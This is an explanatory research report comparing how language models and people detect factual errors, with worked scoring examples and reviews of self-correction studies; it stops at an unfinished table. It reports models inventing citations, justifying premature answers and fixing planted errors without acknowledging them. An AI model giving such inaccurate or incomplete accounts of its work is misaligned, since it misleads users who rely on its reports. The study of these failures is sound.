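# How well language models judge their own factual errors, compared with people, and what external labels change

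## What is being judged, by whom, and how detection is scored

Large language models are programs that learn from large collections of text to answer questions and write prose. Some of what they write is false, and the false parts usually read as smoothly as the true ones. A fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported is usually called a hallucination, and picking out such statements is called error detection. People and language models can both do this, including the model that wrote the answer. Published scores are hard to compare without knowing what kind of error the judges were looking for, what they could consult, and how the researchers calculated the scores.

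In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular models, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", completed at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. DeepSeek's model gave another title and placed it at Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama gave a third, at MIT in 2007. Kalai's dissertation was *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, completed at Carnegie Mellon in 2001.

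ChatGPT could reread its own answer and judge whether it is correct (self-judgement), a different model could judge it (cross-model judgement), or a person could. Someone could also look the dissertation up in the university's library catalogue, which would settle the matter. Without the catalogue, a reader has only the sentence and whatever they remember. The sentence has the right university, the right field and a believable title, so a person who has never heard of Kalai is no better able to spot the mistake than the model.

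### Kinds of error

This report is about factual errors, which are false statements about the world. A faithfulness error is a statement that a supplied document contradicts or does not support, whether or not it is true of the world. A reasoning error is a step that does not follow from the steps before it. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu et al., 2023) gives an example of each. In the factual error, a model credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone. In the faithfulness error, a model summarises a passage that places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the summary places it in the mountain ranges of central Africa. In the reasoning error, a model solving 2x + 3 = 11 correctly reaches 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3.

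Catching these errors takes different abilities. To catch the telephone error, a judge has to know about Alexander Graham Bell. To catch the Nile error, it has to compare two short texts, which it could do without knowing anything about rivers. Checking the equation takes only a division. So a detector that does well on summaries may fail on dissertations, and this can't be predicted from its score on summaries.

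The names used in the literature do not follow these lines. Huang and colleagues classify the botched equation under "faithfulness", and *HAD* (2025), which presents a family of detectors, does much the same with logical errors and with answers in the wrong format or length. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates hallucination from factuality altogether, defining a hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. If a model whose training data stop in September 2023 says in late 2024 that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo, the answer is false, but it agrees with the training data and so is not a hallucination under this definition. If a model is given a document that puts the 2024 Games on Mars and is asked where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is true but still a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues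 define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, which would make the Tokyo answer one.

Bang and colleagues complain that people often mistake TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common human falsehoods, for a hallucination benchmark when it measures factuality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) argues more generally that the choice of definition shapes what a benchmark measures. It classes RAGTruth, a widely used set of answers in which people have marked the offending words, as a test of consistency with supplied text, so a high score on RAGTruth is evidence about faithfulness. Other tests deliberately mix kinds of error. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) combine reasoning, instruction-following, faithfulness and knowledge.

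*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that skill at one kind of factual task does not bring skill at another, though it tested how models answer questions, not how they judge answers. It scored the same models on answering from memory, answering with a search tool, and staying within a supplied document. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% from memory and 62.1% on the document test, while OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% and 36.2%. With search they were almost level, at 73.2% and 74.8%. The tests use different questions, and the memory questions were filtered for difficulty, so the gap between one model's two scores proves little. But both models faced the same questions within each test, and o3 did better from memory while Claude did better on the document test.

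### Detecting, locating and correcting

A judge that calls ChatGPT's answer wrong has detected an error. A judge that identifies the title and the year, but not the university, as wrong has located it. Correcting the error means producing the 2001 title. These are not necessarily three degrees of one ability, since a judge may be able to correct an error without first detecting it.

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured detection and correction separately, using older models and grade-school mathematics. When shown 148 of its own wrong solutions, Claude 3 Haiku labelled 15 of them incorrect (10%), but when asked to check and fix its work, it reached the right answer in 43 (29%). GPT-3.5 recognised 137 of 168 wrong solutions (82%) and fixed 45 (27%). Li's explanation is that a model told to check its work may solve the problem again and reach the right answer without recognising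 the mistake. These results don't show how current models handle facts, but they do show that a correction rate cannot substitute for a detection rate.

The detection figures are also hard to interpret because Li tested detection only on wrong solutions. A model that answered "incorrect" every time would have scored 100%, so GPT-3.5's 82% could reflect an ability to spot errors or a tendency to call solutions incorrect, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

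### What the judge has to go on

A judge working closed-book has only its memory. With a search engine, it can check the dissertation question on a library page. Search doesn't fix every error, though. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, one DeepSeek model answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and Kalai and colleagues doubt that searching would help with a miscount. If the judge is given a document, it can compare the answer with the text. If it is given a reference answer, it only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes this as v = LLM(q, r, c), where the verdict v depends on the question q, the reference r and the candidate answer c. Finally, a judge may have seen labelled examples, which are answers that someone has marked right or wrong. These may teach it what errors tend to look like without containing any information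 about the question being judged.

A reference answer can help human judges a lot. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, two of the authors rated model answers using the official answer and the relevant legal documents. They agreed closely, and the paper credits these materials with making reliable rating possible without specialised legal expertise. Their task would have been much harder without the official answer. However, *Judging Against the Reference* examines how a model judge's own knowledge can cause it to fail even when the right answer is in the prompt.

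A fair comparison between judges requires giving them comparable information. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) classify studies by the information available to the model. They call a set-up unfair if the model can search the web while checking its answer but could not while writing it, and unrealistic if the true answer is used in the check. Comparing a person who has a browser with a model that doesn't is unfair for the same reason, because the result mostly reflects the effect of the browser.

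### Scoring a detector

If 60 of 100 answers are wrong, the base rate (the share of wrong answers) is 60%. A cautious detector flags 12 answers, all of which are wrong. A second detector flags all 100.

| | Cautious detector | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged (true positives) | 12 | 60 |
| Right answers flagged (false positives) | 0 | 40 |
| Wrong answers passed (false negatives) | 48 | 0 |
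| Right answers passed (true negatives) | 40 | 0 |
| Precision | 100% | 60% |
| Recall | 20% | 100% |
| F1 | 33% | 75% |
| Accuracy | 52% | 60% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.17 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are wrong. A cautious detector flags 12 answers, all of them wrong, and a second detector flags all 100. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, which is 12 of 12 for the cautious detector and 60 of 100 for the second. Recall is the share of wrong answers that are flagged, which is 12 of 60 for the cautious detector and 60 of 60 for the second. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would be. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The cautious detector's accuracy is 52%, because it correctly flags 12 wrong answers and correctly passes 40 right ones.

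Cohen's kappa compares actual agreement with the agreement expected by chance. The cautious detector flags 12% of answers. If it placed those flags at random, it would agree with the truth on 42.4% of answers (0.12 × 0.60 from flagging wrong answers, plus 0.88 × 0.40 from passing right ones). It actually agrees on 52%. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, (52 − 42.4)/(100 − 42.4), or about 0.17. The detector that flags everything agrees on 60%, the same as expected by chance, so its kappa is 0. For comparison, *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared a GPT-5.6 Sol judge with human annotators on four models' answers and found 90% to 93% agreement, with kappas between 0.82 and 0.88.

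AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) suits detectors that give each answer a suspicion score instead of a yes or no. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the table, ties count as half. Precision, recall and F1 depend on the score threshold chosen for flagging answers. AUROC covers every threshold, which is one reason two recent benchmarks, *OpenHalDet* (2026) and *HalluScan* (2026), use it as their main measure.

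F1 and accuracy can both rank a detector that has not read the answers above one that has. In *VendorBench-100* (2026), a test of deepfake detection where 79% of the images are fake, one model reached 71.0% accuracy and an F1 of 0.83 while calling every real image fake. Calling all the images fake would have scored higher, with 79% accuracy and an F1 of 0.88. F1 has no term for true negatives, so it adds no extra penalty when a detector never accepts a correct answer. F1 also depends on which class is treated as the target. Cheng and colleagues report that the same verdicts from a model judge gave an F1 of 70.1 for finding contradictions and 86.3 for finding their absence.

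Raw agreement has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't show whether a judge rejects too many answers or too few. The model judge in *Beyond Case Law* agreed with human raters on 88.3% of answers. It rejected an answer the humans accepted in 10.8% of cases and accepted one they rejected in only 0.9%. Treated as an error detector, with the human ratings as the standard, it has a recall of about 97% and a precision of about 72%. Unlike the cautious detector above, it flags too many answers.

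If only 20 of the 100 answers are wrong, the scores change even though both detectors behave as before. The cautious detector still catches a fifth of the errors and raises no false alarms, so it flags 4 answers. Its accuracy rises from 52% to 84% and its kappa from 0.17 to 0.29. The detector that flags everything drops to 20% accuracy, and its F1 falls from 75% to 33%, the same as the cautious detector's.

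Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, want to replace these measures with balanced accuracy, which doesn't depend on the base rate. It is the average of recall and specificity, where specificity is the share of right answers that the detector passes. The cautious detector scores 60% and the indiscriminate one 50%. Their argument is about using detectors to compare how often models err. If a model's true error rate is x, a detector will measure recall × x + (false alarm rate) × (1 − x). The measured difference between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by recall minus false alarm rate, a quantity called Youden's J, and balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2. For models that are wrong 60% and 40% of the time, the cautious detector measures error rates of 12% and 8%, while the indiscriminate one measures 100% for both.

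The argument seems right for that job, but it is weaker as a general answer to who judges better. In one of their cases, with 83 violations among 1,000 responses, the judge they prefer catches 63 and raises 133 false alarms, while its rival catches 47 and raises 69. The preferred judge catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms. Someone who has to check each flag by hand could reasonably choose the rival, unless missing a violation would be a disaster.

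Measures built on precision depend on the base rate, unlike AUROC and balanced accuracy. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) reports error rates from 44.1% to 76.5% for medical image models. One detector had an AUROC of 0.37 on one model's answers, well below chance. Its area under the precision-recall curve was still as high as 0.73 because 76.5% of those answers were wrong.

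But AUROC does depend on the mix of errors. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) shows that when a test contains two types of hallucination, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each type, weighted by how common each type is. A detector that scores 0.9 on easy errors and 0.6 on hard ones gets 0.84 overall if a fifth of the errors are hard, but 0.66 if four fifths are. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) found a similar gap when it tested scores computed from a model's internal states. The best of them reached 0.92 on the most severe errors in mathematics but only 0.75 in history.

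AUROC also needs enough right answers and enough wrong ones. In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), two small models answered only 12 and 5 of 200 trivia questions correctly. Each AUROC compares the wrong answers with those few right ones, and the 95% confidence intervals are 0.13 to 0.36 wide. The best detector was a simple comparison of wording on one model and a more elaborate method, semantic entropy, on the other, but 5 right answers are too few to conclude much from that difference.

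A reader who has recall, precision, the base rate and the number of answers can rebuild the whole table. Recall times the number of wrong answers gives the errors caught, dividing that by precision gives the number of flags, and subtraction gives the remaining counts. Without the base rate, a precision of 100% and a recall of 20% are as consistent with an accuracy of 52% as with one of 84%.

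## Asking a model whether its own statement is true

The easiest way to look for a factual error is to show the model its statement and ask whether it is true. This requires no search engine and no access to the model's internal workings. However, the model may miss the error because it checks the statement using the same memory that produced it.

Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) tried this on a large scale in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, with models from 2023 and 2024. They started from T-REx, a collection of Wikipedia sentences matched to knowledge triples, which are facts written as subject, relation and object, such as (Paul Mounsey, place of birth, Scotland). The model first paraphrased each sentence, keeping the object so that the sentence stayed true. It then rewrote the paraphrase with a believable but false object, such as Ireland instead of Scotland. The researchers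 then showed the same model the true and false sentences separately and asked whether each contained misinformation, yes or no.

This gave 26,803 true sentences and as many false ones, though the researchers used a smaller sample for Llama. They checked 100 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's sentences of each kind by hand, and 99% were true or false as intended. Each prompt also contained ten worked examples with the right verdicts. These showed the model what sort of falsehood to expect, though they gave no information about the sentence being judged. The researchers reported no results without the examples.

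The models either answered at once or wrote out their reasoning first.

| Model | Reasoning first? | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 21.9% | 85.1% | 59.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | 58.2% | 83.8% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | No | 23.3% | 86.8% | 59.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Yes | 58.4% | 84.9% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 52.4% | 84.8% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 68.5% | 89.2% | 78.9% |

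Because half the sentences were false, these figures also give the false alarms. Answering at once, GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 22% of the false sentences and 4% of the true ones. After reasoning it flagged 58% and 11%. So false alarms nearly tripled, although precision barely moved. But the gap between the two rates widened from 18 points to 47, which means the model got better at telling true from false and did not just become more suspicious. (Llama's accuracy is one to three points lower than its precision and recall imply, so one of its published figures is probably wrong.)

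The table doesn't reliably show which model judges best, because each model judged its own sentences. GPT-4 Turbo may have written subtler falsehoods than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could explain why the stronger model scored almost the same.

### Why reasoning helps

A model that must answer yes or no immediately has to recall the relevant fact and compare it with the sentence in a single step. Reasoning lets it do these separately. In the Mounsey example, the model goes through the sentence piece by piece, accepts the part about the album, and then writes that Mounsey is Scottish. It then only has to compare two pieces of text to reach a verdict, much as with the Nile error.

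A model can also misjudge a statement because of facts it has just written down. One true sentence described the Dodge Nitro, a car, as manufactured from 2007 to the 2012 model year. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote down production dates of 2006 to 2011 and called the sentence false. Kadotani and colleagues attribute the error to misinformation in the training data, but they also cite a page that gives 2006 as the start of production for the 2007 model. The model may have confused model years with calendar years.

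If reasoning works by bringing stored facts into the text, it should work best on facts the model has stored well. Models tend to store more facts about things that people write about often, so the researchers used Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how well a fact is stored, adding the views for a triple's subject and object. They sorted the sentences into 20 groups by popularity and compared each group's average popularity with its recall. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.574 (p = 0.008). This correlation is between group averages, and the one for individual sentences is probably weaker.

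In a second, more direct check, the researchers hid the object of each sentence and had GPT-3.5 Turbo fill the gap ten times. The more often it filled the gap correctly, the more likely it was to identify the false version of the sentence as false.

Recall also varied by topic. With reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo caught more than 80% of the falsehoods about geography and companies, but less than 40% of those about people and entertainment. But the detailed results for the weakest topics look unreliable. The reported precision with reasoning is 26.7%, which would mean the model flagged about 88% of the true sentences on those topics, compared with 11% overall.

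### Were these the models' own errors?

Kadotani and colleagues say GPT-3.5 Turbo detected 58.2% of "its own hallucinations", but the model wrote those falsehoods on request, with the truth in front of it. It wrote "Ireland" because it was told to replace "Scotland" with something false. A model that had wrongly stored Ireland as Mounsey's birthplace would write "Ireland" without being told to, and would then check the sentence against the same wrong memory.

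The researchers anticipated this objection and used the gap-filling test to answer it. When GPT-3.5 Turbo filled a gap wrongly, they checked whether its answer matched the one in the false sentence. The median match rate across relations was 3.17%, compared with 0.775% by chance. They conclude that their false sentences reproduce actual hallucinations.

A match rate of 3% doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It doesn't prove the opposite either, because two wrong guesses from the same model need not match. If a model's errors were spread evenly over 30 plausible birthplaces, two of them would match about 3% of the time even if they arose in the same way. A better test would have been to put the wrong answers back into their sentences and ask the model whether each one was true. The researchers had those answers but don't report doing this.

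I would expect recall to be lower on real errors, so the report's working assumption should be that 58% is too high for them.

Models catch the fewest falsehoods on subjects they know little about, which is also where they make most of their own errors. The test covered facts of every kind, including many that GPT-3.5 Turbo would never have got wrong, so it probably overstates how many of its own errors the model would catch.

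### Errors that nobody asked for

Two studies from May 2023 looked at errors that models made without being told to write something false. The models are now old, so the scores are mostly of historical interest, but these errors are closer to the ones that matter.

Adam Kalai, whose dissertation title the three chatbots got wrong, co-wrote *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked six models for five existing references on each of 200 computer science topics, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They labelled a title as hallucinated if a Bing search for the exact title found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the Bing labels on at least 99. GPT-4 had invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6%, and the smaller Llama 2 models between 68% and 77%.

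The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles. A direct question asked whether the reference existed. They asked it ten times and used the share of "yes" answers as a score. An indirect question asked who wrote the work. They asked this three times in separate sessions and had the model estimate how far the lists of authors overlapped. The idea comes from police interviews, where detectives question witnesses separately and compare their stories. If a paper is real and the model knows it, the same names should keep coming up. (Other methods that rely on repeated answers come later in the report.)

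The best direct question reached an AUROC of 0.887 on GPT-4's titles, and the indirect question reached 0.878. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, the indirect question did better than the direct ones. Neither kind of question worked well on the smaller models. Combining the two kinds gave the best result for every model.

The mistakes were often invented titles that resembled real ones. GPT-4 made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and credited it all three times to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The answers were consistent because they came from accurate information about the real book. In other cases, a model produced a real title but could not name its authors.

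The other study, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), used yes/no questions written to make a model commit to an answer too early. One question was whether any US senator had represented New Hampshire and attended the University of Pennsylvania. GPT-4 answered yes and named John P. Hale. When the researchers asked in a new session whether Hale had attended that university, GPT-4 correctly answered that he had gone to Bowdoin College.

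"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" argues that models make false statements because they answer "yes" or "no" before working anything out, and then produce a justification to fit. GPT-4 began its reply with one of those words 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT 98.40%. The paper uses "snowballing" to mean that one false statement leads to another.

Averaged over three tasks, ChatGPT recognised 67.37% of its false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87.03%. Only one of the tasks, a set of questions about senators, tested stored facts. The other two asked about routes between cities, with all the flights listed in the prompt, and whether numbers were prime. On the senator questions, GPT-4 recognised 323 of 435 false claims, or 74.3%. ChatGPT's result is printed as both 98 of 153 and 68.6%, but 98 of 153 is 64.1%.

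Even these figures overstate how well the models recognize their own errors. The researchers had already picked out the suspect claim, so the model didn't have to find it. As in Li's experiment, they also tested recognition only on false claims, so a model that tended to answer "no" would score well even if it couldn't tell true claims from false ones.

The errors were also unusual in that the models often seem to have had the relevant facts. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the senator questions, both models answered all 500 correctly. This suggests that the early "yes" caused the error, though it isn't conclusive because the correct answer was always no. Something similar may have happened with the references, since a model asked for five titles on an obscure topic has to produce five whether or not it has learned five real ones. A fresh question removes that pressure,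 but it doesn't help when what the model learned is wrong. GPT-4 also named Willis Smith as a senator who had attended Dartmouth College, which he never did. When asked again, it repeated the claim and added that he had graduated in 1917.

### Statements with "not" in them

A model's verdict on a statement can change with the wording even when the fact stays the same. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) took items from three existing test sets and had GPT-4o add one "not" to each, which made true statements false and false ones true. After automatic and manual checks, they had 1,950 pairs. They tested four small open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

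In a subset of 1,200 pairs from the HaluEval test set, half of the original statements were true and half were false. Together, the four models labeled 68% of the false statements false and 56% of the true ones true. With "not" inserted, they labeled 82% of the false statements false but only 14% of the true ones true, so they were calling most statements false whether or not they were. Reasoning before answering did not reliably help. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the negated statements rose from 42% to 53%, but Llama-3-8B's stayed at 51%.

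Some of these verdicts may be more sensible than they look. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which industry Richard Hawley belongs to, and the negated answer is that he is not a chef. That is true but doesn't answer the question, so a judge could reasonably reject it. The summarisation items also involve a supplied document, so the results mix factual errors with faithfulness errors. The results don't show how a large 2026 model would perform.

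### Models of 2026

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, ran a closed-book verdict test on much newer models, from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 families. The facts were closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They asked each model to state the fact, to judge the true version, and to judge a version with altered numbers. The researchers supplied the altered versions, so this still doesn't test how well models judge their own errors.

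The table gives the results at low reasoning effort, averaged over the three kinds of fact. The last column is not from the paper. It is the calculated average score of a model that correctly judges every fact it can state and guesses at random on the rest.

| Model | States the fact | Accepts true version | Rejects altered version | Average verdict score | Know or toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
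| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% | 50% |

Davidson and colleagues stress that models judge facts more accurately than they state them. The table supports that, but apart from GPT-5.4 nano, the models score within two points of what they would get by answering from knowledge where they can and guessing the rest. Much of the apparent advantage of judging could come from guessing, since a guess between two options is right half the time and a guess at a basketball score is almost always wrong.

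Guessing can't explain all of this, though. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 stated the right score 50% of the time, but accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of altered ones. If it had known half the scores and guessed on the rest, it would have averaged 75%, but it averaged 84%. In a separate experiment, smaller open models trained on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, could recognise the facts before they could produce them. So a model, like a person, can sometimes recognise a fact that it can't recall, and the close match in the table may be partly luck.

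Some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning looks like guessing. In two cases it judged the numbers given for a 2002 lottery draw without any record of the draw. It accepted them in one case on the grounds that statements in such prompts are often accurate, and rejected them in the other on the grounds that they were probably invented to test for hallucination.

More reasoning did not help much either. When the researchers raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium, it accepted more true statements (90%, up from 82%) but rejected slightly fewer altered ones (61%, down from 64%). Gemini 3.1 Pro's results hardly changed. Kadotani and colleagues found that reasoning helped, but they compared it with no reasoning, whereas these models reasoned in both conditions. A little reasoning may be enough for a model to write out a fact it has stored, but no amount will supply a missing fact.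 *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit when models ranked their own solutions to mathematics, coding and puzzle problems. Extra computation made the rankings steadier, but some wrong solutions still consistently ranked above right ones.

Self-judgement matters most for the facts that a model can't state correctly. GPT-5.4 rejected 64% of altered versions overall. If it made no mistakes on the facts it could state, it rejected only about 35% of the altered versions of the facts it couldn't. The same calculation gives about 51% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are the lowest values the averages allow, and the true ones may be higher.

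A model's own errors may also be harder for it to reject than randomly altered numbers, because they were plausible enough for the model to produce. Davidson and colleagues have some evidence on this. They asked models whether a song had held a given position on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs, in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held that position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. There seems to be no published test in which the models of 2026 judged their own factual errors without looking anything up.

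## Whether a model judges its own errors worse than another's

A model may miss its own error because it lacks the correct fact, or because it has the fact but sticks to the answer it already gave. GPT-4 seems to have missed errors for both reasons with the senators in the last section, since when asked again it corrected its claim about John P. Hale but repeated the one about Willis Smith.

Detection rates alone can't show whether a model misses its own errors because it lacks the knowledge to spot them or because it wrote them. The three models Li tested recognised between 10% and 82% of their own wrong solutions, but none judged another model's solutions, so the low scores might have nothing to do with authorship. Having the models judge each other's errors would not settle the question, because some models make more obvious mistakes than others. A cleaner test keeps the wording of the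 error the same and changes only its apparent author. If a model corrects the error when it is attributed to someone else but not when it is attributed to the model itself, lack of knowledge can't explain the failure.

### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, ran this test on 14 open models that did not reason at length before answering, including four Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched off. Chat software labels each message as the user's or the model's, and a researcher can write the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. In the paper's example, Tsui asked what 1 + 1 is and put "The answer is 3" either in the user's message or in the model's reply. The model corrected the error in the user's message but not the one in its own reply.

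The first set has 286 trivial slips of this kind with numbers and letters. For the second, GPT-4.1 planted mistakes in 1,313 solutions to grade-school word problems. The third has 448 harder problems with real mistakes made by a language model that was not among those tested. The table gives the average share of errors that the 14 models corrected.

| Test set | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Error in the reply, then "Wait" |
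|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Grade-school problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as 1 − (share of errors corrected when they appear in the model's reply ÷ share corrected when they appear in the user's message). An error counts as corrected if the model then reaches the right final answer. On the grade-school problems, the average shares are 18.3% and 88.1%, which gives a blind spot of 79%. The average blind spot over all models and test sets is 64.5%.

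That figure is the share of corrections that models stop making when the error is moved into their own reply, not the share of errors they miss. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that Tsui retrained had a blind spot of only 21% on the harder mathematics, yet it left 77% of the errors in its own replies uncorrected. The blind spot was small because the model corrected only slightly more of the users' errors.

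Results also varied widely between models. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 98% of the errors in its own replies, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning switched off, corrected 0.4%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, tested separately, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

These models clearly left errors uncorrected that they could have fixed. It is less clear that they judged the errors and found nothing wrong, because nobody asked them to judge anything. A model's own "The answer is 3" looks like a finished reply, so the obvious next step is to stop, whereas a user's message calls for a response. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the words from the effect of where they appear in the conversation, and limits the claim to conversational role.

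Adding "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%. The error was still in the model's own reply, so appearing to have written it did little to stop the model from correcting it once it continued. But "Wait" is a strong hint that something is wrong. Every item contained an error, so the test doesn't show how often the same hint would make a model abandon a right answer.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. The median example in several ordinary training sets contains no words such as "Wait" or "However", while the median examples in two large sets written by reasoning models contain 30 and 170. Retraining Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of those sets raised the rate at which it corrected its own replies to the grade-school problems from 2% to 36%. Over 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, so the model probably learned more about rechecking its work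 than about arithmetic.

Some evidence also suggests that the role marking itself matters. Tsui measured how the model's internal activations differed between the two conditions, then shifted them towards the user-message pattern while the error stayed in the model's reply. Llama 3.1 8B's correction rate on the grade-school problems rose from 2% to 26%, compared with 65% when the error was in the user's message. A random shift of the same size had no effect.

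### Asking for a check every time

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem that nobody had asked the model for a check. They planted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's written reasoning and then, in every condition, told the model to audit its reasoning and name any wrong result. The baseline added nothing else. The other four conditions repeated the false step just before the instruction, in a user message, a user message beginning with "Wait", a calculator's output, or a system message labelled as memory.

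They ran 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 paired tasks in each. Their measure is the explicit-correction rate, the share of tasks in which the model names the false step and rejects it, according to a Qwen2.5-72B judge. Some of the results, with the reported increases added to the baselines, are:

| Model and task | Baseline | User message | Calculator | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
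| Llama 3.3 70B, arithmetic | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ordering puzzles | 0% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning, arithmetic | 53% | 50% | 53% | 83% |

Ten of the 12 combinations had at least one significant increase, and the largest increase in each was between 23 and 93 percentage points. Nine still had a significant increase after correcting for the number of comparisons.

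A second copy of the false step also draws the model's attention to it, which alone could explain the increases, without the change of author. To test this, Chen, Su and colleagues put the second copy inside Qwen2.5-72B's own reasoning. That raised the rate only from 17% to 23%, compared with 70% when the copy was in the memory message. The difference was 47 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 27 to 67. The interval is wide because there were only 30 tasks, but it is far from zero.

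The paper concludes that the failure is largely an artefact of the role label, but its other controls make this doubtful. When the researchers kept the system message but replaced the word "memory" with a nonsense tag, the rate fell from 70% to 30%, no better than putting the claim in plain brackets (33%). Much of the largest effect therefore comes from the word "memory". A memory could also be the model's own record rather than another author's. The ordinary user message, the clearest case of a different author, reached only 43%.

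The false step often didn't mislead the models. In the baseline, Qwen2.5-72B gave the right final answer in 77% of the tasks and Llama 3.3 70B in 70%, although they explicitly rejected the false step in only 17% and 0%. They had recalculated without mentioning the mistake. None of the relabelled conditions changed final-answer accuracy significantly. Chen, Su and colleagues say the baseline lacks "addressability", which a separate message provides by giving the model something it can name and reject. Failing to mention an error matters to someone who needs errors flagged, but it is a different failure from believing the error.

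Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence that authorship matters. On arithmetic problems it had previously solved, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim 83% of the time when the claim was planted in its own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside. This is hard to reconcile with the 77% accuracy in the audit experiment, though the researchers selected the tasks differently.

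The main experiment included only tasks on which the model had already failed to correct the false step unprompted. It contained no true steps, so it can't measure the false alarm rate. A model that rejects more claims from outside might also be rejecting true ones.

### Models trained to reason

Reasoning before the answer removes most of the blind spot on these tasks. Tsui tested Qwen3-14B, which has the same stored knowledge whether its reasoning is on or off. Averaged over the three test sets, it corrected 12% of the errors in its own replies with reasoning off and 84% with reasoning on. Some reasoning models had slightly negative blind spots, meaning they corrected more errors in their own replies than in the user's message.

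Chen, Su and colleagues found a similar result for DeepSeek-R1, which explicitly rejected the false step in all 57 of its trials, including those without a copy. Qwen3-30B was an exception and still gained 30 points from the memory message. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the last section covered, also reason before they answer, so the 64.5% average is probably a poor guide to them. But a model that reasons can't calculate a birthplace or a book title the way it can recalculate an arithmetic answer.

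### Reviewing in a new session

A simpler remedy is to open a new session and give the model only the finished text. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model than most of those above. The model wrote 30 items, a mix of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and five errors were then inserted into each. It reviewed the items under four conditions, and Song scored its findings against the list of 150 errors.

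| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 | Factual errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
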